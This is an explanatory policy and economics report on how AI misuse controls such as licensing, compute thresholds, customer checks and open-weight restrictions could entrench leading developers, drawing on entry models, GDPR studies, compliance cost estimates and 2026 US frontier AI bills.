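# How AI misuse controls can entrench leading developers and concentrate power

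## The two risks and the four kinds of control

AI misuse controls are rules and company practices meant to stop people from deliberately using artificial intelligence to cause serious harm, such as by attacking computer networks or making weapons. Most are of four kinds: licensing of AI models, legal duties that begin at a set amount of computing power, identity checks on customers, and restrictions on publishing models for anyone to download. These controls can also make it harder for new or smaller developers to compete with the leading companies, and can leave fewer people in control of a powerful technology. Researchers, companies and legislators have disagreed since about 2023 about how large this side effect is and whether better design can avoid it.

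### Misuse and power concentration

Research in chemistry illustrates how AI could be misused. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. The program produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. A list of formulas is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make the substance. But another group gave a language model internet access and remote control of an automated laboratory, and reported that in some cases it would plan and carry out workable syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The fear behind many misuse controls is that a general-purpose model will let people with no training both design and make such substances.

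Power concentration means that a small group gains control over decisions that others can no longer check or reverse. In AI, it could begin with dependence. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that the provider of a foundation model (a large model that customers adapt to many tasks) can unilaterally cut off any customer, and that a withdrawal could ruin every business built on that model. If one company's model did the daily work of tax offices, hospitals and newsrooms, and had no rival of similar quality, the people who run that company could set terms that a government could not refuse without halting its own work.

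Nothing on that scale has happened, but Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes a milder case, in which hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model. Their makers could still switch to another developer. However, a leading developer can be controlled by a few people. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, an entity set up by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This is ordinary corporate control as long as courts, legislators and competitors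 can restrain the company, but it would become power concentration if they no longer could.

A measure against misuse can worsen this second risk because it usually works by reducing the number of people who can use a dangerous capability without permission. Protection against power concentration depends on having many independent holders of the capability, so that customers can switch suppliers and no supplier can dictate terms. If only three approved companies may offer a model that can design viruses, a terrorist has only three well-guarded companies to target, but a health ministry that needs the model for vaccines also has only three suppliers. Vipra and Korinek describe the trade-off in terms of market structure. A few dominant producers may take more care over malicious use, since competition pushes companies to release products early and spend less on safety. Freely available models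 reduce concentration but give malicious actors more to work with. Vipra and Korinek add that a flaw in one dominant model can spread to everything built on it. Having fewer suppliers may therefore reduce misuse without improving overall safety.

### Where the four controls act

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article, divides the AI supply chain into four layers. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, which form the bottom layer. Cloud companies buy the chips in bulk and rent out computing power, or "compute". Developers use it to train models, and application makers build products for users on those models. Each of the four controls applies at a different point in this chain.

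Licensing forbids a developer to train or release a model until an authority has approved it. The developer must give the authority evidence about the model's dangers and wait for a decision. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for releasing frontier models (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) and possibly for developing them. They also discuss a lighter option, in which a supervisor penalises breaches of safety standards but developers don't need permission in advance. Licensing is usually called de facto when developers need approval in practice although no law requires it, as has arguably been the case in the United States since mid-2026.

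A compute threshold applies at the training stage. It attaches legal duties to a model or its developer once training has used more than a set number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The developer estimates the total and, if it exceeds the threshold, must meet requirements such as notifying an authority, testing the model or applying for a licence. The threshold itself only determines who must comply with these requirements. It is attractive because a developer can calculate the number before anyone knows what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using compute as an initial filter but concede that good data or new algorithms can also produce leading performance.

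Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which lawmakers borrowed from banking, require a seller to verify who its customers are and to report or refuse some of them. A cloud company may have to check the developers who rent its chips, and a developer may have to check the people who use its models. The seller and the customer may also be competitors. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and develops rival models. Under trusted access, a developer gives a model's riskiest capabilities only to vetted users, such as security professionals looking for flaws in their own systems.

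Restrictions on open-weight models apply at release. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it acquires in training. A restriction may ban publication of the most dangerous models or allow it only after certain tests. These restrictions target open release because the developer cannot reverse it. Once copies circulate, nobody can check who uses the model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so vetting customers becomes pointless for that model.

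### Market, regulator and political power

The complaint that AI regulation "concentrates power" can refer to three different situations. A market is concentrated when a few companies account for most of the sales or hold most of an input that everyone needs. Costs alone can cause this, as with water pipes, without any misconduct. Regulatory capture means that officials make or apply regulation to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. It can happen even in a trade with thousands of small businesses, where a licensing board of local tradespeople can keep newcomers out. Political power is concentrated when a small group makes public decisions that voters, courts and legislatures can no longer undo. A government could gain such power by commandeering the models of ten companies, even if those companies compete fiercely.

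One kind of control can lead to another. Vipra and Korinek list growing regulatory capture among the possible results of a concentrated market. *An Antimonopoly Approach* describes how a few AI companies could gain political influence through their wealth and their hold on the information that citizens receive. These arguments about what is likely draw on experience with earlier technology companies. Each link needs its own evidence. A company's high share of revenue doesn't prove that an agency serves it, nor does a successful lobbying campaign prove that a legislature can no longer change its mind.

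### The incumbents in late 2026

An incumbent here is a developer that already leads the market when a rule takes effect. The most useful public estimates of who leads in computing power come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
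|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

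The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

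AI revenue is growing quickly and going to few sellers. Anthropic's annual run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), which relies on a press report with anonymous sources. Run rates extend the revenue of a recent period over a full year, and companies calculate them in different ways. Closed models attract about 80% of use and 96% of revenue compared with open models, according to researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech cited by Brookings.

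The leaders still face competition. Anthropic had only $1 billion in annual revenue at the start of 2025 and has since overtaken OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) places this rise among the fastest for any company of that size. OpenAI's revenue has barely moved in two months, according to Forlini, while Google has been gaining users and Amazon has released its first open model. Yet in 2023 Vipra and Korinek already named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable models, with Meta spending heavily to catch up. All four are among Epoch AI's five. Amazon, the newcomer, was already one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world. The order at the top therefore changes more readily than the membership, although three years is a short time to judge by.

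### Why so few companies lead

Most of this concentration has causes other than misuse controls, mainly that a leading model costs a great deal to create and comparatively little to run for one more customer. Economists write the average cost per customer as *F/q + c*, where *F* is the fixed cost of creating the model, *q* the number of customers and *c* the cost of serving each one. If *F* is $1 billion, a developer with ten million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100,000 has to recover $10,000. The larger company can charge less and still make money, so Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several.

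Compute is the largest part of the fixed cost. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $100 million or more. By 2025 OpenAI was spending $16.3 billion a year on cloud computing and Anthropic $6.8 billion, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These totals include the cost of running models for customers, which is not a fixed cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and half for research and training, which would put research and training at about $8 billion. Commitments for coming years are larger. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects about half of the cost to fall due by the end of 2030. A newcomer needs investors willing to fund spending on this scale and suppliers with chips to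 spare. *An Antimonopoly Approach* puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95%.

Data and staff add to the advantage. Large technology companies hold emails, documents, videos and search records that outsiders cannot buy, and generating artificial training data as a substitute takes more compute. People who know how to build a frontier model mostly work for companies that have built one, so a newcomer has to pay enough to hire them away. Leading developers have also stopped publishing details of their methods. These obstacles are much lower just behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek found plenty of engineers, cheaper hardware and intense competition, much of it from open models.

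Some people in the industry doubted from the start that the barriers were real. In a leaked 2023 memo, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection, because small models could learn from the outputs of large ones. Vipra and Korinek respond by citing later research, which found that such imitations matched the originals on general queries but lacked their breadth. The doubters had a better case in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open model. According to Nicolas (2026), in the personal essay *The moat is moot*, R1 ranked second among the 105 models that Epoch AI tracked, at a fraction of its rivals' price. Nicolas still expects the leading companies to stay ahead by moving faster.

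A concentrated market is therefore no evidence that misuse controls have done harm. Critics charge that the controls cause entrenchment, a lasting increase in how hard it is for new or smaller developers to displace incumbents. To support that charge, they have to show that a control adds an entry barrier (a cost, delay or permission that a newcomer must overcome to compete) beyond those that compute, data and staff already create. This may be difficult at the frontier, where a company with a $16 billion computing bill will hardly notice the price of a licence application, though it may well notice a delay of several months.

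### What cheaper capability changes

Frontier AI is getting more expensive, but any fixed level of ability is getting cheaper. Nicolas cites two estimates that prices fall tenfold or thirteenfold each year, and gives the example of text at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens (word fragments) between 2021 and 2024. These are prices for using a model. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability is also falling, though not necessarily at the same rate.

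This changes how many developers a misuse control has to cover. Suppose that at first only five companies can train a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, few enough for an authority to inspect. Some years later, better chips and methods mean that several hundred start-ups and university groups can afford to train an equally capable model. If the authority leaves the rule unchanged, the five companies still comply, but an attacker can get the capability from another developer. If it widens the rule, it must license hundreds of developers, have cloud companies check far more customers and stop small teams from publishing their models. For some dangers, it could let the control lapse once defenders have had time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues note that automated searches for software flaws might help defence more than attack, provided defenders find and repair the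 flaws first. It is hard to see an equivalent repair for a new pathogen.

Widening the rule extends it from the part of the market that a few large companies dominate to the part where competition is strongest. Compliance also costs more there relative to training. If the tests and paperwork for one model cost $1 million, they add 1% to a training bill of $100 million. Once an equally capable model can be trained for $1 million, they double the bill, unless they have become cheaper too.

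## How compliance costs keep smaller developers out

A safety test or legal review costs roughly the same whether a model has ten thousand customers or a hundred million. It is a fixed cost, like the cost of training. If complying with a rule costs $2 million a year, a developer with $20 million in sales spends 10% of its revenue on it, while one with $20 billion spends 0.01%. If the smaller developer raises its prices to cover the cost, its customers can leave.

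A cost that grows with sales does less harm to competition than a fixed one. If an automated check costs 10 cents per customer, developers that charge the same price spend the same share of their revenue on it, whatever their size. Small companies may also pay more for identical work. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, gives an example from Californian privacy law in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). The official estimate for a risk assessment was $6,768, based on 120 hours of work by a company's own staff. Many small businesses have no staff who can do this work and would have to hire a consultant, who would cost $17,760 for the same hours at a typical rate.

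### Delay, uncertainty and liability

Delays in approval can also be a barrier, though they don't appear in the direct costs of compliance. Suppose a leading company earns $80 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10% to that. Each month of waiting for approval costs it about $670 million in sales, but it can keep selling the previous model. A start-up with $60 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a month has one year to earn money or find new investors, and a four-month review uses up a third of that time. The start-up is more likely to fail because of the delay, even though the large company loses far more money.

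Uncertainty about what a rule requires is a barrier for developers. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, surveyed 650 German app developers about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Administrative burdens troubled 85% of them, additional costs troubled 48%, and 36% didn't know the law's details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the problem. Uncertainty can also influence customers. A hospital unsure whether a start-up's model meets the rules may instead buy from a company with a large legal department.

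Liability is the risk of having to pay a fine or damages if something goes wrong. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine is 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. A company with annual revenue of €100 billion therefore risks 4% of that revenue, while a company with €1 million risks twenty times its revenue. Investors in a small company have to consider the possibility that a fine will bankrupt it, even though authorities rarely have reason to do that. However, the threat of a huge judgment may restrain a company with few assets less than it restrains an incumbent, because the smaller company can lose only what it has.

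The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that technology-specific rules entrench incumbents because large companies are the best organised to shape them. The argument rests on history and political theory, not on measurements of the effect. Dickinson would pass few such rules and rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm. Relying on the courts would spare developers much of the paperwork. But they would learn which precautions were sufficient only after someone had sued, so a small developer could face an unknown expense instead of a known one.

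### How many developers a market can hold

A standard model of competition shows when a fixed cost reduces the number of companies. Suppose that *n* equal developers sell the same product and that the price *P* falls steadily as their total sales *Q* rise, so that *P = a − bQ*. Serving one more customer costs *c*. Each developer chooses the quantity *q* that brings it the most profit, given what the others sell. The result is

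*q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))*

and each unit then sells for *(a − c)/(n + 1)* more than it costs to serve. Multiplying the quantity by this margin gives each developer's earnings before fixed costs:

*earnings = S/(n + 1)²*, where *S = (a − c)²/b*.

*S* stands for the size of the market, which is not the same as revenue. A monopolist would earn a quarter of *S* before fixed costs. Earnings fall with the square of *n + 1* because a new competitor takes some of the others' sales and lowers the price.

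Newcomers keep entering as long as they can expect to earn back the fixed cost of competing, *F*. Entry therefore stops when *S/(n + 1)²* has fallen to *F*, which gives

*n = √(S/F) − 1*, rounded down to a whole number.

In the following illustrative figures, earnings and fixed costs are totals over the life of one model, and the cost of the rule is added to *F*.

| Market size *S* | Fixed cost without the rule | Cost of the rule | *√(S/F) − 1* | Developers that fit |
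|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3.5 billion | none | 4.35 | 4 |
| $100 billion | $3.5 billion | $20 million | 4.33 | 4 |
| $100 billion | $3.5 billion | $1 billion | 3.71 | 3 |
| $100 million | $3.5 million | none | 4.35 | 4 |
| $100 million | $3.5 million | $20 million | 1.06 | 1 |

Both markets start with four developers. In the large one, each earns $4 billion against a fixed cost of $3.5 billion, so a rule can cost each developer up to $500 million before the market has room for only three. In the small one, the limit is $500,000. A $20 million rule therefore removes no developers from the large market but leaves only one in the small market. Even a $1 billion rule, fifty times as expensive, would remove only one developer from the large market. Who has to comply therefore matters more than how much compliance costs. Exempting the small market from the $20 million rule would save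 three of its four developers, while cutting the rule's cost to zero would do nothing for competition in the large, frontier market.

The model treats all developers as equal, but incumbents have already paid to build their AI systems. If the four developers in the large market have each spent $3.5 billion, a new rule that costs each of them $1 billion doesn't drive any out, because each still earns $4 billion. But when one of them later fails, nobody replaces it, because a newcomer would have to spend $4.5 billion to earn $4 billion. The rule therefore entrenches the remaining developers, which a count of companies in the first years after the rule wouldn't show.

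The model also assumes identical products and a fixed cost that stays the same, although the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability is falling. It leaves out delay, liability, and companies that give AI models away and earn money elsewhere. It also leaves out the rule's benefits. If safety testing made hospitals more willing to buy AI, *S* would grow and the market could support more developers. A rule that prevented a serious attack might be justified even if it left a monopoly.

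### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money. In the large market above, each of the four developers clears $0.5 billion after fixed costs. After the $1 billion burden reduces them to three, each survivor earns $6.25 billion, pays $4.5 billion and clears $1.75 billion. The $20 million rule drives no one out and costs each of the four $20 million. On these figures, a profit-seeking incumbent should oppose the $20 million rule and welcome the $1 billion one if it expects to survive.

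Economists call a deliberate attempt to make such a gain "raising rivals' costs". *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. With predatory pricing, a large company loses money now for a monopoly it may never get. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because a rival with higher costs sells less and the dominant company can then raise its price or take more of the market. It doesn't require large financial reserves, and it can be hard to reverse. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other government regulations among the possible means, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the company that sought it.

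The strategy is profitable when the dominant company can raise its price by more than its average cost has risen and still keep its existing level of sales. Suppose a rule costs the dominant company $1 per user and its smaller rivals $5. If the rivals raise their prices enough for the dominant company to charge $3 more without losing sales, it gains $2 per user. How far prices can rise depends on the customers, and if they would stop buying rather than pay more, the dominant company gains nothing.

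A rule can put smaller firms at a disadvantage even if it treats everyone alike. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of *Pennington*, an American mining case. An industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small producers, which relied on labour, than for large ones, which relied on machines. Similarly, a duty to keep a permanent team of safety testers would cost little extra to an AI company that already has one.

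*Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, notes that the original theory mainly concerned costs that rise with output, and extends it to fixed costs. A flat licence fee is a fixed cost. It doesn't change what a small developer pays to serve one more customer, so a developer that stays in the market has no new reason to raise its prices, and the incumbent gains only if the fee keeps someone out. Identity checks that cost a small developer more per customer could help the incumbent even if everyone stays. In both cases the theory explains why an incumbent might want a rule, but it can't show that a particular company lobbied for one for that reason.

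### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The GDPR is useful evidence because it placed similar duties on companies of very different sizes and economists have studied it closely. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews their work and concludes that most of it, though not all, found harm to firms. Two studies directly address market concentration and entry.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Their sample was 27,303 of the most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They visited each site 14 times between late May and early December 2018, as if from France, and used software to record which outside suppliers each page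 contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, and by 25% among advertising suppliers. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly. The increase in concentration was about the same whether or not a site used a tool for requesting visitors' consent, which suggests it came from the websites' own choices and not from visitors refusing to share data with lesser-known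 companies.

Most of the effect was temporary. By the end of 2018, concentration across all suppliers was back where it had started, although advertising remained 6% more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less cautious. The use of suppliers had also been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, so some of the recovery may have been unrelated to it. An index of 171 is also far below 2,500, the level at which American regulators then considered a market highly concentrated, though this partly reflects how broadly the study defined the market.

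The effects on apps were larger and lasted longer. Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect, and around a third of all apps left within a few quarters. The apps that left were mostly little used and together had about 3% of the market. The fall in new apps was more serious. Entry dropped by 47%, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the higher cost kept out future successes along with the failures. The apps that did enter had more users on average, as expected if each needed more revenue to cover a higher fixed cost. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand to estimate that consumers' benefit from apps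 would eventually fall by about a third.

Neither study had a proper control group, because websites and developers all over the world changed their behaviour. This is a particular problem for the app study. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50% of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Either the GDPR reached almost everyone or something else was removing apps. Janßen and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. Google removed hundreds of thousands of apps under its own policies, but mostly in 2017, the year before, and new apps became just as scarce in Apple's store. Apps that asked for sensitive data were also about twice as likely to leave within one quarter. In a paper on the GDPR's economic effects, the French data protection authority (CNIL 2025) maintains that such estimates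 are valid only if the policy has reached its full effect and researchers can tell what would have happened without it. Neither condition clearly held in 2018. CNIL has an interest in the matter because it enforces the law, but its objection is fair.

The size of these effects does not carry over to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to almost any website or app that handled Europeans' data, however small, so it resembles a rule imposed on the $100 million market in the example above. It also reduced income directly, with 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reporting lower revenue. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities adds costs but does not affect the developer's source of income. The websites' behaviour is more relevant. They protected themselves by keeping the best-known suppliers, and a bank or hospital choosing between AI models under a new law could do the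 same, even if the law exempted small developers. The app study suggests, more tentatively, that the main loss may be companies that never start, which would be hard to detect in an industry where few start each year.

### What AI rules cost to comply with

Estimates of what AI rules cost mostly come from people with a view on whether the rules should exist. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter obligations, costed a draft of the EU's AI Act. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers the European Parliament's version, the most demanding one under discussion, rather than the law the EU later adopted. For each model, it includes five extra staff for at least three months of internal testing, an outside evaluation, and documentation with quality management. The total is about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.34% of an estimated €61 million investment.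 For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it is €1.4 million, or 0.07% of €2 billion. The Future Society calls these costs negligible, and for these developers they probably are, but relative to investment they are about nineteen times higher for the smaller model.

The estimate assumes that the five testers join the safety teams that leading companies already had, so a newcomer without such a team would have to pay for one too. It also assumes that every developer has staff costs of €41 million, a figure based on OpenAI's accounts. A developer with the same hardware but only €5 million of staff costs would spend about 3.4% of the investment on compliance for the smaller model, instead of 1.34%.

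Governments have estimated the burden of complying with related rules. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office put the cost for a high-risk system under the Act at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, so the figure doesn't apply to frontier models as such. In the United States, the Commerce Department under President Biden proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report to it every quarter. According to Rinehart, the department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on these reports, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups called that far too low. Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance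 officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Such a wide range is a reason to distrust this method, though government estimates of paperwork also have a poor record.

| Rule | Who made the estimate | Cost to one developer | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Future Society, in favour of stricter rules | €0.8–1.4 million per model | About 1–1.5% |
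| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | German statistical office, cited in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* | $600,000, then $100,000 a year | 0.6% at the start |
| Proposed US reporting rule | US Commerce Department, cited by Rinehart | 333 hours a year, or about $33,500 at $100.61 an hour | 0.03% |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Peko Wan, payments executive, cited by Rinehart | $570,000–815,500 a year | 0.6–0.8% |

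The training run in the last column costs about as much as GPT-4's did. Even the highest compliance estimate is under 2% of that, and training is only part of what a frontier developer has to pay for. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which aims to make the industry accessible to smaller companies, estimates that competing with the leaders takes tens of billions of dollars in chips and several billion a year to run the models. On any of these figures, paperwork isn't what keeps newcomers away from the frontier. However, the compliance estimates don't include delay, liability, or the cost of changing a model that fails its tests, and any of these could be much larger.

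There seem to be no public estimates of developers' compliance costs for two American state laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to public bodies, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The duties look modest. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), developers have 15 days to report a safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York, where they will also have to register. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. However, New York's regulators can write further rules, so developers can't yet know the full cost there.

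A deliberately high guess for compliance is ten lawyers working full time for a year, which would cost about $2 million at $100 an hour. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier version of the California bill, estimates that a training run at the bill's compute threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. The Future Society's estimate for a model of the same size is far higher, at €2 billion, mainly because it includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. The lawyers would add 2.5% to the cost of an $80 million run. In the $100 million market above, the same $2 million would raise the fixed cost from $3.5 million to $5.5 million, and the market could support only three developers instead of four.

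## Licensing and approval before release

A developer that needs a licence has to wait for a decision, and the authority may refuse. Either could cost the developer far more than compliance paperwork, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. Most safety laws instead let a company sell a product and punish it if the product does harm. The main reason to require a licence anyway is that punishment sometimes comes too late, as when a model has already helped someone make a pathogen or a developer has published weights that it can't recall.

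### From early proposals to three bills

Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for frontier models in 2023 and named centralisation of control over AI and capture of the regulator among the risks. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed approval procedure, with the approval of drugs and aircraft as precedents. It covers only the largest AI projects and requires approval both before large-scale training and before deployment. Salvador concedes that some developers may deploy without permission and that experiments on models may be unreliable. The scheme also needs a way to let safe models leave the process early, because otherwise a small developer with a harmless model would have to go through the same process as a company whose model could design a virus.

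A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have barred developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Its definition of deployment, reproduced on congress.wiki, includes open-source release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a minimum penalty of $1 million a day and considers that high enough to deter even the largest companies, which now looks doubtful. A full year of penalties would come to $365 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October 2026. The same penalties would bankrupt a start-up with $60 million in the bank in two months.

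Three further proposals appeared in late 2026, and none is law. Congresswoman Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November (Targeted News Service). Three other House members outlined the SAFE AI Act the same day (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

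| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The developer needs approval |
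| Party support | Democratic | Both parties | Democratic |

Only MONITOR is a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, which grew out of an executive order and export controls in June 2026. SAFE comes close because it would prohibit developers from releasing models that fail the government's standards. FRONTIER is less like a licensing regime, but its text has the most detail on how a law might sort developers by size.

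### What triggers a review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version Congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in July, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $50 million over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if those amounts are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Very large developers must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. Trahan's November revision may have different figures.

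Supporters say the tiers protect newcomers. One argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, that smaller innovators could keep building technology instead of dealing with red tape. Co-sponsor Congressman Scott Franklin says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill applies only to a "handful of companies".

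The tiers spare small developers, but they also exempt some well-funded ones. A developer has to pass both tests to count as large, so one that has spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing does not. It might be a start-up that hasn't launched a product, or a developer that gives its models away. Exempting such companies helps competition but does nothing against misuse, because a model's usefulness to a terrorist depends on what it can do, not on its developer's revenue. Counting affiliates together at least prevents a large company from avoiding large-developer status by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no revenue.

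Money thresholds also mean that a growing company faces a jump in requirements when it crosses one. At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $5 billion in a little over three weeks, so a company growing that fast has little reason to slow down to avoid the top threshold. A rival just below the threshold has more reason to hold back. Still, money thresholds are easier on newcomers than a licence that depends on compute alone, under which a university that trained a covered model would need the same approval as Google. In its announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as covering frontier models but doesn't give a numerical threshold, which would determine how many developers the rule would reach.

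Approval before training stops a dangerous model from being built, so nobody can steal it, but officials have to judge a model they can't yet test. Approval before release gives them a model to test but doesn't prevent the company's own staff from misusing it in the meantime. SAFE would have evaluators test models before internal use too. For open-weight developers, the most important trigger is publication. FRONTIER's July text gives the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This prevents a company from getting a model through review as a closed service and publishing the weights a month later without a new assessment. It also makes open release harder to defend than closed release, because the developer has to consider what the model can do once users have removed its safeguards.

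### Evidence and testing

A licensing authority needs evidence from the developer about a model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards against them and the security of the weights. FRONTIER's July text requires large developers to publish much of this in a framework that explains which risk thresholds they use, how they decide whether a model has crossed one, how they protect the weights and how they respond to incidents. This requirement can expose a company that has never tested whether its model helps with biological weapons. But developers choose their own thresholds, so a careless developer could set them high.

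The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" practices, including industry practices. Only a few companies work at the frontier, and what they already do tends to become the accepted practice. They can meet the requirement by describing their existing work, while a newcomer with an unusual model or safety method has to persuade an auditor that its approach is as good as the familiar one.

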